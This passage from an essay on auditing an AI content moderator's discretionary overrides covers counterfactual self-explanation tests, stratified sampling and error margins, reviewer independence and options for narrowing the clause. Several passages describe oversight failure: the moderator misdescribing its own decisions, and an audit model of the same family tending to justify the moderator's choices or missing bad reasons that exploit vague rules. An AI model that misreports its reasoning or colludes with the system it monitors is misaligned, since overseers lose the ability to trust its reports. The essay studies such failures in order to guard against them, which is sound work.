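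The auditor can also ask the moderator to make the smallest edit to a post that would reverse its decision, then have it judge the edited post. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this method. Suppose the moderator leaves a post up and says it would remove the post if "called my mother" were deleted. If it also leaves the edited post up, it has described its own decision wrongly.

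A moderator's stated reason for an override can be accurate and still be a bad reason. For example, if the stated reason is the author's large audience, and the override disappears whenever the author has fewer than a million followers, the reason is accurate but the moderator has applied a condition that isn't in the clause.

### Which 1,000 decisions to check

In the running example, reviewers judged 380 of the moderator's 1,000 overrides to be wrong. Reading every override each month would be expensive, so suppose the reviewers have time for 1,000 posts of any kind. A random 1,000 of the 20,000 rule matches would contain only about 50 overrides. If *s* is the share of overrides that are wrong and *n* the number reviewed, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

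margin = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

If *s* is 38 percent and *n* is 50, the margin is about 13 points, and it would be about the same if 30 percent were wrong. The auditor could say only that between 24.5 and 51.5 percent of overrides were wrong. The clause does more good than harm only if fewer than 50 percent of overrides are wrong, or fewer than 25 percent if leaving up an attack is three times as bad as removing a good post. The range includes both thresholds, so it is too wide for a decision about the clause.

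Reviewing 500 overrides and 500 removals instead narrows the margin of error for overrides to about 3 points. The margin would be about 4 points, but the reviewers have read half of the 1,000 overrides, so only the other half are uncertain. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin by √((1,000 − 500) / (1,000 − 1)), or 0.71. With the smaller margin, the auditor can say that the clause passes the easier test but fails the harder one.

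Drawing separate samples from different groups is called stratified sampling. Because this sample heavily overrepresents overrides, the auditor has to weight the results.

| | All posts | Reviewed | Found wrong | Posts each one stands for | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 1,000 | 500 | 190 | 2 | 380 |
| Removals | 19,000 | 500 | 10 | 38 | 380 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 | | 760 |

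Without the weights, 200 mistakes in 1,000 posts would look like an error rate of 20 percent. The correct estimate is 760 / 20,000, or 3.8 percent. Its margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, almost the same as with a simple random sample, so the audit gets a better estimate for overrides with little loss of precision in the overall error rate. The estimate for removals is still rough, at 380 refused exceptions, plus or minus about 230. If that estimate matters most, the reviewers should read more removals.

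The audit sample has to include removals because a review of overrides alone would miss cases where the moderator refused to make an exception. Such a review would tend to make the platform stricter, whereas authors' appeals tend to make it more lenient.

Strict overrides aren't among the 20,000 matches, so they need a separate sample. Suppose the moderator removes 30,000 other posts a month, and 300 of those break no rule. A random 1,000 of the 980,000 posts outside the slur rule would probably contain none of the 300. A random 1,000 of the 30,000 removals would contain about 10. Reviewers would read each removed post alongside the rule the moderator cited and decide whether the rule's text covers the post.

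### Who should check

The margins above account for random sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes, which matter most when bad removals are rare. If 10 of 500 removals were bad and reviewers wrongly objected to 2 percent of the rest, they would report about 20 bad removals, and the platform would think it had refused twice as many exceptions as it had. Other reviewers should therefore read every post whose removal the first panel objected to, mixed with some whose removal it accepted.

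As in appeals, reviewers should decide each post before they see the moderator's decision or its reason. They should receive overrides and removals mixed in random order, so that they can't guess the decision from how the posts are grouped. After deciding, they can read the moderator's reason and say whether it changes their minds.

Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of checking can also improve the work of the people who do it. In a randomised trial published in 2017, the legal scholar Daniel Ho studied food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington. Half of them took part in peer review, in which pairs visited the same restaurants, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The pairs disagreed 60 percent of the time. On later solo inspections, the peer review group recorded more violations than the other inspectors, and their results seemed to vary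 less. Moderation reviewers could discuss disagreements in the same way, as long as they record their independent decisions first.

An audit model can read all 20,000 matches and grade whether the written policy supports each decision. It should come from a different model family than the moderator. O'Herlihy and Català warn that an audit model with the same base as the moderator may tend to justify the moderator's decisions, making them look more secure than they are. If both models share a mistaken assumption, the audit model will accept the moderator's bad reasons that rest on it.

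Using an audit model from a different family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The platform can measure the risk by giving each candidate audit model the 190 overrides that reviewers found wrong and counting how many it approves.

Audit models can also accept a bad reason that cites a real rule. O'Herlihy and Català tested theirs on some decisions they had deliberately corrupted. Together with a program that checked whether cited rules existed, the model caught 115 of 123 cases with a reversed decision, but only 54 of 77 with invented grounds. The missed cases exploited subjective rules whose wording left room for interpretation, and an open-ended discretion clause leaves at least as much room.

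Outside auditors have less reason than internal ones to protect the platform. The Digital Services Act's conditions for out-of-court dispute bodies include financial independence from platforms, relevant expertise, and pay that doesn't depend on the outcome. These conditions would suit outside auditors too. Papaevangelou and Votta note that very large platforms must already undergo third-party audits. An auditor of overrides would also need the stored posts and prompts, which the public database doesn't contain.

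In one of its first cases, about a breast cancer awareness post on Instagram, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta continuously check a statistically representative sample of automated removals, in order to reverse mistakes and learn from them. The Board later rated Meta's response "not comprehensive" and recorded that Meta said it was doing this work but had published nothing to demonstrate it. The recommendation covered only removals, so the checks would have found refused exceptions but not posts that Meta wrongly left up.

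Language models have made the question urgent again. When the Oversight Board requested advice on testing and auditing them in October 2026, it disclosed that it had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. Its access may give it a better view of the system than any outside researcher has, but others won't be able to check its conclusions unless it can publish some of the evidence.

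### What to change

An audit is useful only if the platform acts on it, and the right action depends on which kinds of override are most often wrong. Suppose reviewers check 500 of a month's 1,000 overrides. They find that 150 involve jokes between friends, and that 120 of those are wrong. That implies 300 such overrides in the month, 240 of them wrong. Suppose also that the other 700 include 140 mistakes.

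The platform could narrow the clause so that it no longer covers jokes, send those 300 posts to human reviewers, or suspend all overrides. The table assumes that reviewers would decide nine in ten of the jokes correctly. The last two columns give the total harm as an equivalent number of wrongful removals, first if leaving up an attack is as bad as a wrongful removal and then if it is three times as bad.

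| Action | Attacks left up | Good exceptions lost | Harm if equally bad | Harm if three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the clause | 380 | 0 | 380 | 1,140 |
| Narrow it | 140 | 60 | 200 | 480 |
| Send jokes to people | 164 | 6 | 170 | 498 |
| Suspend all overrides | 0 | 620 | 620 | 620 |

Suspending overrides is better than doing nothing only if leaving up attacks is much worse than removing good posts. Suspension may still be sensible for a few days if a new model suddenly doubles the override rate or the records turn out to be false. Narrowing the clause and using human reviewers are about equally good, so the choice might depend on what the reviewers cost. O'Herlihy and Català propose a similar division of work for Reddit. By their calculation, communities with clear enough rules and defensible enough decisions account for 78.6 percent of decisions, and people would review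 the rest.

None of these actions restores the 380 exceptions that the moderator refused. Some of those may involve a kind of post for which the moderator already makes good exceptions, but not reliably. If reviewers nearly always agree about that kind of post, and the policy writers can describe it without opening an obvious loophole, the policy writers should add an exception for it to the rule, as they did for quotations from court proceedings.

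Before adopting any change, the platform should rerun its fixed panel of test cases and repeat its bias tests, since narrowing the clause could mean that mainly one group loses exceptions. It should also restore the ten wrongly removed posts found in the sample.
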